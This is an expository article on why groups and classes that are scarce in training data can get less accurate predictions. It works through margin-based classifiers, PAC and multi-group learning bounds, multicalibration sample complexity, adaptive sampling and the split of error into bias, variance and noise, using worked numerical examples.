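# How unequal amounts of training data lead to unequal accuracy across groups and classes

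## How a small share of the training data can mean lower accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, e.g. an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a skin lesion to "benign" or "malignant". Developers usually collect training data, i.e. past cases with their correct labels, and run a learning algorithm that finds a rule fitting those cases, instead of writing the rule by hand. They then judge the rule by its error on new data, which is the share of cases outside the training set that it gets wrong. They often report this error as one figure for the whole population.

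A classifier's overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, and a classifier gets half of that group wrong and everyone else right, the overall error is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 0% = 5%, the same as for a classifier that gets 5% of every group wrong. If the group makes up 2%, the classifier could misclassify every member and still reach 98% accuracy. In *How big data is unfair*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2014) gives the example of a social network that classifies user names as real or fake. A 5% error might come from uncertainty that no method could remove, or it might mean that the classifier does no better than chance on the names of ethnic minorities.

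Hardt also gave a reason, based on the number of training examples, to expect the errors to fall on small groups in particular. Stating it exactly requires some terms, mostly from geometry.

### Boundaries and margins

A linear classifier represents each example as a list of numbers x, called its features, and computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side.

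In a made-up example, six lesions each have a score for size and a score for irregularity. The three benign ones lie at (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the three malignant ones at (3,3), (3,4) and (4,3). The data are separable, meaning that a straight line can divide the classes without error. The vertical line where size equals 2 separates them, and the closest lesions are 1 unit away. The diagonal where the two scores add up to 4 also separates them, and its closest lesions, (1,1) and (3,3), are √2 ≈ 1.41 units away. No separating line can be farther from its closest lesions, because (1,1) and (3,3) are only 2√2 apart and the line has to pass between them.

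The diagonal is the maximum-margin classifier for these data, also called the hard-margin support vector machine. Stanford NLP's *Support vector machines* gives the intuition that a boundary in the middle of the empty space seems safer than one close to the examples of either class. With labels y of +1 and −1, the method finds the weights w with the smallest ‖w‖² for which y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The smallest margin is then 1/‖w‖. In the example, w = (½, ½) and b = −2.

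In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) use the term "support vectors" for the examples that meet the constraint exactly. Only these examples determine the boundary. Moving the other four lesions further away from the diagonal, or removing them, would not change it. But adding one benign lesion at (2,2) would shift the boundary to the line where the measurements add up to 5 and halve the smallest margin. Cortes and Vapnik also cite a bound on the expected error, which is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This ratio was as low as 0.03 on one real problem. The bound applies to the average over the population, so an overall error of 3% is compatible with a 30% error on a tenth of the population.

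If a malignant lesion sat in the middle of the benign ones, no line would separate the classes. To handle such cases, Cortes and Vapnik introduced the soft margin, which lets each example fall short of the constraint by some amount ξ but adds a penalty for the shortfall. In the form now common, the algorithm minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ, where the constant C sets how much the shortfalls count relative to the width of the margin. They summed the shortfalls instead of counting the errors because minimising the count is NP-complete, which means that no generally efficient method is known. The sum weights all examples equally, so a group that supplies a tenth of the data supplies only a tenth of the terms. Where two groups need different boundaries, Hardt expected a soft-margin machine to learn essentially the majority's boundary.

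### Why logistic regression ends at the same boundary

Logistic regression is another common way to fit a linear classifier. It penalises each training example by log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x + b). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when the data are separable, the weight vector ends up pointing in the same direction as that of the hard-margin support vector machine, even though the formula doesn't refer to a margin. The proof assumes no penalty on the weights and training by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each lower the total loss.

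The reason is the exponential. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling all the weights changes no prediction but lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this distinction between scale and direction as the essential one. As the scale grows, examples far from the boundary stop mattering, because an example's contribution to the next step shrinks roughly as e^(−u), where u is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When that length is 1, an example at distance 1 contributes about 2.7 times as much as one at distance 2. When the length is 10, it contributes about 22,000 times as much. In the limit, the direction is a weighted sum of only the nearest examples, which is the condition that characterises the support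 vector machine.

Convergence is very slow. For almost all data sets, the remaining difference in direction shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Other training methods, such as the widely used Adam, can lead to a different boundary. If the constant b is treated as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, gradient descent keeps b small along with the other weights, whereas the standard support vector machine keeps only the other weights small. Within these limits, a theorem about maximum-margin classifiers also applies to logistic regression trained for long enough. Soudry and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes and, under restrictive conditions, to a single layer of a deep network.

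### Classes, groups and measures of error

A class is a label that the classifier predicts. A group is a part of the population, such as an age band, whose members may have any label. Either can be scarce in the training data. For example, few patients may have malignant lesions, and few of the healthy or the sick patients may be over eighty. Scarcity affects classes and groups differently because moving the classifier's decision boundary trades errors on one class for errors on the other, whereas a group normally has members on both sides of the boundary. Some papers define groups differently. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines each group by both an attribute and a label, such as men with blond hair when the task is to predict hair colour.

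The simplest measure of error is zero-one error, the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain why it is unsuitable when one class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. A program that always answers "benign" has a zero-one error of only 5% but finds no cancers. Its balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes with equal weight, is (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%. The corresponding measure for groups is worst-group error, the error rate of the group with the most errors relative to its size. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 (under 1%) showed blond men. It correctly classified 94.8% of new photographs overall but 41.1% of those in its worst group.

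The error measure also determines which classifier is best, even with unlimited data. The classifier that minimises zero-one error picks the class with the largest P(class) × P(features | class), while the one that minimises balanced error picks the class with the largest P(features | class). If 5% of lesions are malignant, and a lesion's appearance is twice as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones, the first classifier labels it benign, because 0.05 × 2 is less than 0.95 × 1, and the second labels it malignant. A rare class may therefore have a high error rate simply because the developer chose to minimise total mistakes, and more data in the same proportions would not change that.

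### Hardt's argument from sample size

Hardt argued that machine learning is not fair by default, even if the training data contains no trace of past prejudice. With a fixed set of features, a classifier generally improves as the number of training examples grows. A minority by definition supplies proportionately fewer examples, so predictions about its members tend to be worse.

The first premise, that error tends to fall as the number of examples grows, is a rule of thumb about learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples. It has some support from theorems of probably approximately correct learning, which state how many examples suffice for a given accuracy. A group's position on its learning curve depends primarily on its number of examples, not its share of the data. One percent of a hundred million records is a million records, which may be plenty for a simple task.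 A small share lowers accuracy when the total is small enough that the smaller group is still on the steep part of its curve.

Hardt's argument assumes that what the classifier learns from the general population "does not transfer to the minority faithfully". If both groups form one homogeneous population, every additional example may improve accuracy for both, and a group with few examples of its own need not have lower accuracy. For example, a classifier that recognises printed digits hardly needs separate samples from left-handed and right-handed readers. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of examples that are informative about the group, including those from other groups.

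What a classifier learns from the majority can also make it less accurate on a minority. In Hardt's example of classifying user names as real or fake, a short and common name suggests a real person among white Americans. In some other ethnic groups, real names are far more diverse, and many people have a name that few or no others share. A feature that suggests a real name in one group may therefore suggest a fake one in another. Hardt argued that such differences make the problem of scarce data much worse.

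He was pessimistic about a purely technical fix, because anyone who found a way to get a better model out of less data would also use it to improve results for the majority. This seems right about general improvements in method, but it is less persuasive as a forecast that the gap will stay the same size. Learning curves flatten, so a method that doubles the value of every example raises accuracy more for a group on the steep part of the curve than for one that has reached the flat part.

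### Why unequal accuracy can harm people

Hardt describes a hypothetical college that reviews most applications carefully but decides minority applications by coin toss. Suppose that 10% of applicants are from the minority, half of the applicants in each group are qualified, and the college judges all other applicants correctly. It then decides 95% of cases correctly. It also admits half of each group, so comparing admission rates would not reveal the problem. Yet a qualified majority applicant is certain to be admitted, while an equally qualified minority applicant has a 50% chance. Half of the minority students it admits are unqualified.

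The stakes are higher in medicine, where *One Size Fits None* (2025) examines subgroup differences in three prediction tasks (mortality, triage and the failure of transplanted organs) and calls for routine reporting of performance by subgroup. It is more contentious whether every accuracy disparity is unjust. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models that perform as well as possible for every subgroup will generally not perform equally well for all of them, because the best attainable performance depends on each subgroup's data distribution.

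### Too few examples, or another cause

A single measurement of the gap in error between two groups cannot distinguish a shortage of examples from a higher error floor, which is the error that remains however much data is added. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a group's error is 2% + 1/√n, where n is the number of its own training examples, and that nothing transfers between groups. With 9,000 examples from the majority and 1,000 from the minority, the errors are about 3.1% and 5.2%, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If both groups have a hundred times as much data, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points. If the minority's floor is 6% instead of 2%, the gap starts at 6.1 points, falls to 4.2 with a hundred times the data, and never drops below 4.

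Several things can raise the lowest error rate a model can reach for a group. The features may carry less information about that group, or its labels may contain more mistakes. The task may also be harder. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) discusses how differences in breast density complicate cancer diagnosis for some women. Such explanations can be plausible but misleading. The same review cites experiments on two large collections of chest X-rays which suggest that the accuracy gap between men and women stems mainly from peculiarities of the datasets, possibly including label errors and recording quality, rather than from anatomy.

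The way developers train a classifier can matter as much as the data. The hair-colour classifier of Sagawa and colleagues correctly labelled 99.9% of the training photographs in its worst group, but only 41.1% of new photographs from that group. When they retrained it with a strong penalty on large weights, it got 40.4% of the training photographs and 37.8% of the new ones right. Accuracy on new photographs was similar, but the first classifier had fitted the group's examples and failed to generalise from them, which more photographs might well improve. The second misclassified most of the group even in training, because under 1% of the examples could hardly affect the average loss, and that would still be true with more photographs in the same proportions. The question for any measured gap is therefore how much of it would remain however many examples developers gathered from the smaller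 group.

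## What worst-case theorems guarantee for a small group

Learning theory gives upper limits on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. These limits depend on the number of training examples and on how many different rules the learner could have chosen. They are called "worst-case" because they hold for every possible distribution of the data. When the limit is computed separately for each group, it is looser for a small group. This is the usual formal support for Hardt's claim that minorities tend to get worse predictions, but it is weaker support than it appears.

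### Probably approximately correct learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework in 1984. A learner picks one classifier from a fixed set, such as all linear classifiers. "Approximately correct" means the chosen classifier's error is at most ε higher than that of the best classifier in the set. "Probably" means this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky training sample can mislead any learner. The set is PAC learnable if some learner achieves this for every ε, every δ and every distribution of the data, given enough examples. Theorists call the setting "agnostic" if they do not assume that the set contains a perfect classifier.

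The derivation of the basic bound for a set of H classifiers starts with a single classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the data. The probability that this classifier gets any given example wrong is its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of errors among n independent examples differs from the true error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²).

A learner, however, chooses its classifier after looking at the data, and it tends to choose one whose training error is flatteringly low. The bound therefore has to cover all H classifiers at once. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the probability that any of the H training errors is off by more than ε is at most 2H·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

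ε = √( (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set has a training error within ε of its true error. This property is called uniform convergence. It implies that the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best classifier in the set, because the chosen classifier's training error can be at most ε too low and the best one's at most ε too high.

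The number of classifiers in the set matters little, because the bound depends only on its logarithm. Going from a million classifiers to a trillion only doubles ln H, from 13.8 to 27.6. The number of examples matters more, but halving ε takes four times as many examples.

There are infinitely many lines in a plane, so for linear classifiers the formula needs a replacement for ln H. The standard replacement uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Lines can produce all eight labelings of three points that form a triangle. No set of four points allows all sixteen labelings. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3, and that of linear classifiers with p features is p + 1. By Sauer's lemma, lines can label 500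 points in at most 20.8 million of about 3 × 10^150 conceivable ways. The logarithm of this smaller count roughly replaces ln H, and the number of examples needed grows as d/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

The limit shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n if some classifier in the set is perfect and the learner picks one that makes no training errors. Doubling the data then halves the limit. A classifier with a true error above ε gets all n examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−nε), so the union bound gives ε = (ln H + ln(1/δ))/n. The limit shrinks faster because one mistake is enough to rule a classifier out, whereas telling a 20% error from a 21% error requires averaging out a lot of chance variation.

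### Why a looser limit is not a gap

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training examples, of which 500 come from a minority, and chooses among a million classifiers, with δ = 0.05. The numerator in the formula is 13.8 + 3.7 = 17.5. For the majority, ε = √(17.5/19,000) ≈ 0.03, and for the minority, ε = √(17.5/1,000) ≈ 0.13. The minority's ε is √19 ≈ 4.4 times as large because the majority has 19 times as many examples. If the chosen classifier got 5% of each group's training examples wrong, its true error could be as high as 8% for the majority and 18% for the minority. In the perfect-classifier case, the limits are about 0.2% and 3.4%. The minority's limit is then 19 times the majority's, but the difference in percentage points is smaller.

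The two numbers are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that the minority has a higher error. The true error could be 5% on both groups, even though the limits differ.

The minority's error is probably well below its limit. The separate calculation ignores the 9,500 majority examples when it bounds the minority's error. If the groups had the same distribution, all 10,000 examples would count for both, and the minority's limit would drop from 0.13 to 0.03. The union bound is also loose, because it adds up the failure probabilities of a million classifiers as if no two could fail on the same sample, but similar classifiers mostly fail on the same samples. Finally, the limit has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and the actual one is unlikely to be the worst.

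The limit also doesn't rule out a real accuracy gap between groups, because it only restricts the difference between training error and true error. For instance, Sagawa and colleagues' heavily penalised hair-colour classifier did about as badly on its worst group in training as it did on new photographs.

Proving a gap requires a lower bound on the minority's error that exceeds the upper bound on the majority's. A classical lower bound from 1989 implies that for every learner there is some distribution on which it needs on the order of d/ε examples, even if a perfect classifier exists. The population being studied may have a different distribution and need fewer.

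Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, ranked four groups in a US census data set by the sample size that would guarantee that a linear model treats similar people similarly. Black men ranked first, with only 2,616 records in the data, and white men ranked third, with 19,174. Balashankar and Lees recommended collecting more data on Black men in particular. They called the sample sizes "lower bounds", but their formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient, not necessary. A developer with fewer examples loses the guarantee, but the model may still treat similar people similarly.

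These worst-case bounds never improve when a developer discards data, so they cannot explain why subsampling works. Bounds that account for each class's margin are more informative about how to treat a small class.

### Competing with the best classifier for every group

In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) describe a population in which a different linear classifier labels each of two groups almost perfectly. If one group is much smaller, the large group's classifier can satisfy the PAC definition for the whole population, no matter how badly it does on the small group.

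Their alternative definition starts from a set of classifiers and a collection of groups, which may overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a single predictor whose error on each group is at most ε above that of the best classifier in the set for that group. This requirement covers every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The benchmark therefore differs between groups. If the best classifier for one group gets 20% of it wrong and the best classifier for another gets 2% wrong, a predictor with those same error rates meets the definition. Multi-group learning addresses only the part of a gap that comes from a shortage of data or from neglect in training.

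If the groups don't overlap, the developer can train a separate classifier for each. Overlap makes this harder because the classifiers can conflict. For example, the best classifier for women and the best one for people over eighty may disagree about women over eighty. Training a separate classifier for each combination of memberships avoids the conflict, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many of them almost empty. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach performs poorly when there are many groups.

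The number of examples that Rothblum and Yona's algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The formula above shows why, since the number of groups would appear alongside H inside the logarithm. For a thousand overlapping groups with 500 examples each, the minority's limit would rise only from 0.13 to 0.16. A small group increases the number of examples needed, because finding one member of a group with share γ takes about 1/γ draws from the population. The sample size that Rothblum and Yona state also contains a factor 1/δ⁴, which is 160,000 for δ = 0.05, whereas the sample sizes for later algorithms grow only with ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks.

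Zero-one error is an average over individuals, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to it. But uniform convergence fails for the false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive. Rothblum and Yona show this with a population of N equally common types of people, only one of which is truly negative. (Their printed proof swaps the two labels.) A classifier that labels everyone positive has a false positive rate of 100%, because it is wrong about the only negative type. But a sample without that type contains no false positives, so the estimated rate is zero. The chance that m examples all miss it is (1 − 1/N)^m, and getting this below 5% takes about 3N examples, or 30,000 if N is 10,000. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no fixed sample size works for all populations.

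This problem affects any rate within a rare subset, including the error rate within a small group. This is why the definition of multi-group learning excludes groups with a share below γ.

Other measures fail because they can make it impossible for one predictor to be best for every group at once. Rothblum and Yona combine accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently. They then construct two overlapping groups for which the best label for the shared members is positive when the measure is computed on one group and negative when it is computed on the other. More data cannot resolve this conflict. It cannot arise with zero-one error, because predicting the likelier label for each person is best for every group.

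### What group size costs

Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu published a simpler algorithm in 2022. It pairs every classifier with every group, and each pair is active only for members of its group. After each training example, the algorithm shifts weight towards the active pairs that predict well. For a new person, it picks a classifier at random, using the average weights of the pairs that are active for that person. With F classifiers and G groups, the extra error on a group g is at most about √(ln(F·G)/(n·P(g))), where P(g) is the group's share of the population. Since n·P(g) is the expected number of training examples from the group, this limit shrinks as the group's own sample grows, as it would if the algorithm were learning for that group alone.

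The faster rate also carries over. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, assume that every group has a perfect classifier in the set, though not necessarily the same one. A group's error then falls roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is now its number of examples. For all groups with a share of at least γ, it is enough to have

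n ≥ C · ( (d_H + d_G)·ln(1/(γε)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (γε)

examples in total, where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the groups, and C is a constant. The collection of groups may even be infinite. If the smallest group makes up 5% of the population, the factor 1/γ is 20.

The learner behind this result looks for a rule that fits all the training data and agrees, within each group, with some classifier in the set. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that finding such a rule is NP-hard in general, even when fitting a single classifier is easy. When there are few enough groups to list, they suggest fitting one classifier per group on half the data and using the other half to combine them. The logarithm in the formula is partly unavoidable. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) gives a lower bound of order (1/ε)(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)), where ε is the largest allowed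 share of the whole population that is both in a given group and mislabeled.

Sun and colleagues show that a group can have the 1/n rate without a perfect classifier. It is enough that the set of classifiers contains the best possible one for the group and that no member of the group has a probability of a positive label too close to 50%. Their predictor achieves the 1/n rate on groups that meet this condition and the 1/√n rate on the others, without requiring advance knowledge of which groups meet it. With 500 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/n is 0.002 and 1/√n is 0.045. Two groups of equal size can therefore have very different guarantees if one contains more ambiguous cases.

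Some theorems weight a group's error by its share of the population, which makes them look stronger for small groups than they are. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, proves that learning with a weighted extra error of at most ε takes about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. If ε is 0.01, a group with a 5% share can have an extra error of 0.01/0.05, or 20 percentage points. For a group with a 1% share, the limit is 100 percentage points, which any predictor meets.

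To get the extra error within each group down to ε, Okoroafor's general algorithm must reach a weighted error of γε, where γ is the group's share of the population. This multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/γ², which is 400 for a 5% group. If each person belongs to only a few groups, and a program can list them, a different algorithm multiplies the number by 1/γ, or 20, the same factor as learning the group on its own.

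### Calibrated probabilities for every group

Many programs output a probability instead of a label. Such a program is calibrated if 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. A program can be calibrated over the whole population but overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for another, because the errors cancel. Multicalibration requires the program to be calibrated within every group in a given collection.

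Plain calibration to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples. This standard is undemanding, since a program that gives everyone the average risk meets it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01, this is a million examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants. The first algorithm, from 2018, needed about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure of error. If the number of groups stays fixed, 1/ε² is still enough, because the developer can estimate the average outcome for each combination of group memberships.

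The hardest case in the proof gives an intuition for the third power. It has about 1/ε types of people, and a fairly small collection of groups that forces any multicalibrated program to get nearly every type's probability right to within about ε. Estimating one probability that precisely takes about 1/ε² examples, so estimating about 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³.

The measure of error again weights each group by its share, P(g), so the miscalibration within a group can be as large as ε/P(g). To guarantee an error of ε within a 5% group, a developer using this theorem would have to aim for ε/20, which takes 20³ = 8,000 times as many examples. Predicting more about each person takes still more examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that want to predict the average length of a patient's stay,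 its variance and its skewness (how much occasional very long stays stretch the distribution). For k such linked quantities, where k is at least 2, the number of examples grows as 1/ε^(k+2), or about 1/ε⁵ for these three.

### Choosing which group to sample

All of these results assume that the data are sampled at random from the population, so a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies about 5% of the examples. A developer who can choose where to collect the next example can do much better.

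*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) considers k hospitals with different patients and assumes that a single perfect classifier exists for all of them. Collecting enough data at each hospital to learn from that hospital alone takes k times as many examples as one hospital would need. Blum and colleagues reduce the factor k to about ln k if the learner may give each hospital its own classifier and k is not much larger than the VC dimension.

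Their algorithm first learns a classifier from an equal mixture of all the hospitals' patients, with an average error of at most ε/4. At least half of the hospitals must then have an error of at most ε/2, since otherwise the average would exceed ε/4. The algorithm identifies these hospitals by testing the classifier on a small sample from each one, assigns them the classifier, and repeats the procedure with the rest. For 64 hospitals, it needs about six rounds, each of which requires roughly as much data as learning from one hospital, plus the test samples.

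A single classifier for all the hospitals is harder to obtain, because one learned in a later round may do badly at a hospital that has already dropped out. Blum and colleagues keep sampling from every hospital and take a majority vote among classifiers, at least 60% of which are accurate at any given hospital. This raises the factor to about (ln k)². Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) lowered it to ln k in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* and proved that it cannot go lower in general. Uniform convergence at every hospital would take on the order of k times the data, and neither algorithm achieves it. Both require only that the classifiers they use be accurate, so a sample that is too small for the worst-case formula may still be enough to learn from.

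Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, dropped the assumption that a perfect classifier exists. They treat learning as a game in which one player chooses classifiers and the other shifts weight towards the groups with the highest error. These weights determine which groups the next examples come from. The method needs about (ln H + k·ln(k/δ))/ε² examples in total for k groups. The examples needed for extra groups are added to those needed to learn one group, whereas earlier bounds multiplied the two numbers. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended this to infinite sets of classifiers, with about (d + k)/ε² examples. The benchmark is the lowest worst-group error that any single classifier in the set can achieve, which is a weaker standard than matching each group's own best classifier.

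Collecting data in rounds saves examples when the developer doesn't know in advance which groups are hard to learn. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives a construction that illustrates this, described here for 100 groups and up to constant factors. One group takes d examples to learn, ten take d/10 each, and the other 89 take d/100 each. Data from one group doesn't help with any other. A developer who has to order all the data at once must request d examples from every group, or 100d in total, because any of them might be the hardest. With three rounds, the developer can take d/100 examples from every group, then d/10 from each of the 11 that still have high error, and finally d from the last one, for a total of 3.1d.

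In general, if a perfect classifier exists, collecting all the data at once takes about dk/ε examples, and spreading collection over about ln k rounds reduces this to (d + k)/ε. Three rounds reduce it to roughly (d√k + k)/ε. Without a perfect classifier, the best algorithm that Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao found needs about √k rounds to reach (d + k)/ε² examples.

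## Splitting a group's error into bias, variance and noise

A classifier can have a high error on a group because the features don't fully determine the group's labels (noise), because none of the classifiers the learner can choose from suits the group (bias), or because the training sample happens to be misleading (variance). In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) proved that the accuracy gap between two groups is the sum of the groups' differences in noise, bias and variance. More training examples reliably reduce only the variance.

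### How the decomposition works

The definitions rest on a thought experiment in which a developer trains the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size. Consider all members of a group who have the same features. The optimal prediction for them is their likelier label, and noise is the share of them for whom it is wrong. The main prediction is the label that most of the trained classifiers give. Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of trained classifiers that disagree with the main prediction. Averaging over all members of group a gives

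error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a),

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

| (N(0) − N(1)) + (B(0) − B(1)) + (V(0) − V(1)) |.

The differences between groups in bias, variance and noise can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. A minority group with less noise but too few training examples may have the same error as the majority, and a developer who looked only at the gap in error would miss the shortage of data.

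For squared error, the usual measure when predicting a number, the three parts add up to the total error. Zero-one error needs a correction. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain record survive, so the noise is 20%, and 70% of the trained classifiers predict survival. The main prediction is then optimal, the bias is zero and the variance is 30%. The error is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%, less than the 50% you would get by adding noise and variance, because a classifier that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. The theorem therefore multiplies the noise by 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which gives 8% + 30% = 38%. Where the main prediction is wrong, variance is subtracted, because disagreeing with a wrong prediction reduces the error. Under zero-one error, the noise part also depends somewhat on the amount of data. If more data led every classifier to predict survival, the noise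 part would rise from 8% to 20%, while the variance part would fall from 30% to zero.

### Which remedy fits which part

Classifiers trained on larger samples tend to agree more, so extra examples reduce variance. Reducing bias requires a richer set of classifiers. A straight line can approximate a curve well over a short stretch, and training tends to fit the stretch where most people are, so a linear model may fit the majority well and the minority poorly. A penalty on large weights can also add bias. In these terms, Sagawa and colleagues' first hair-colour classifier, which failed on its worst group only in new photographs, had a variance problem. Their heavily penalised classifier, which failed on its worst group even in the training photographs, mainly had a bias problem.

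A developer can reduce noise only by measuring something new about each person. If the best possible predictor misclassifies 10% of one group and 20% of another, a classifier with the same features can equalise the error rates only by making more mistakes on the first group. Chen and colleagues consider it unethical to randomise some predictions for this purpose in clinical tasks.

It is hard to measure the parts separately. Retraining on random subsamples reveals the variance, but no method of estimating noise comes with a guarantee of converging on the true value unless the developer makes assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues therefore also fitted a learning curve to each group's error, of the form

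error = c·n^(−β) + δ.

The floor δ combines the noise with any bias that remains with unlimited data, so the curve can show how much of a gap more data would remove, but not whether reducing the rest would require new features or a richer model. The estimate of δ is also uncertain, because the first term dominates at practical sample sizes.

### Three prediction tasks from 2018

Chen and colleagues first used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether people in a US census data set earned more than $50,000. Only 33% of the 32,561 records were for women, yet the classifier made fewer mistakes on women than on men. One likely reason is that only about 10% of the women earned that much, compared with 30% of the men, so predicting "no" was more often correct for women. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the classifier wrongly predicted "no"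 for 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men.

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap in this false negative rate by 40%. The fitted curves imply that the gap would settle at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. The curves imply that more data would hardly change this gap, which would stay at about 8 points.

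The direct estimates of noise were less conclusive. Comparing each person with the most similar others gave estimates of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another method gave 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women. The ranges for men don't overlap, so at least one method must be wrong about the amount of noise.

Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested that the recorded features might explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

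The second task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using word frequencies in their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black patients had nearly the same death rate as Hispanic patients (10.9%, against 10.3%) but a much higher error. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps shrank. Among cancer patients, though, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that more data would not help, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

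The third task was to predict a book review's rating, from 1 to 5. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that enough data would close the gap. But floors this low also imply that word frequencies could predict ratings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe because people can use similar words and choose different ratings.

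Chen and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on extrapolation. They held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. This is good evidence that the original gap came from a shortage of data, at least for the linear model in that test.

### A gap that no amount of data closes

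To isolate bias, suppose each person has one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. For 95% of people, the label is positive when x is above 0. For the other 5%, the minority, it is positive when x is below 0. If a learner must use a single threshold on x, its best choice is to predict "positive" above 0, which gives an overall error of 5% and a minority error of 100%. Training on a billion examples instead of a thousand would only bring the learned threshold closer to 0, so it wouldn't reduce the minority's error.

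Changing the groups' proportions in the training data only shifts errors from one group to the other. At any value of x, a prediction that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the two groups' error rates add up to 100% for every classifier that uses x alone. If the minority supplied 60% of the training examples, the classifier would learn the minority's rule and misclassify everyone else. The worst-group error therefore can't fall below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

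Adding group membership to the linear score as a separate term only shifts the minority's boundary. The best shift moves the boundary beyond the range of x, so everyone in the minority gets the same label, and half of those labels are wrong. If the developer adds the product of x and group membership as a feature, the classifier can reverse the rule for the minority, and the error falls to zero.

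The same mistakes can therefore count as bias or as noise, depending on whether the data include group membership. If they do, the optimal prediction is always right, and the error is bias. If they do not, 5% of people at every value of x have the less likely label, and no classifier can distinguish them from the others. The error is then noise, which only a new feature can reduce.

The soft-margin machine in *How big data is unfair* also fails the minority because it has to choose one boundary for two groups that need different ones. The minority loses out because of its small share of the data, not its small number of examples. Hardt added that no efficient algorithm is known for learning an arbitrary combination of two linear classifiers. This obstacle matters most when the data do not record group membership, since otherwise a developer can fit each group's classifier separately.

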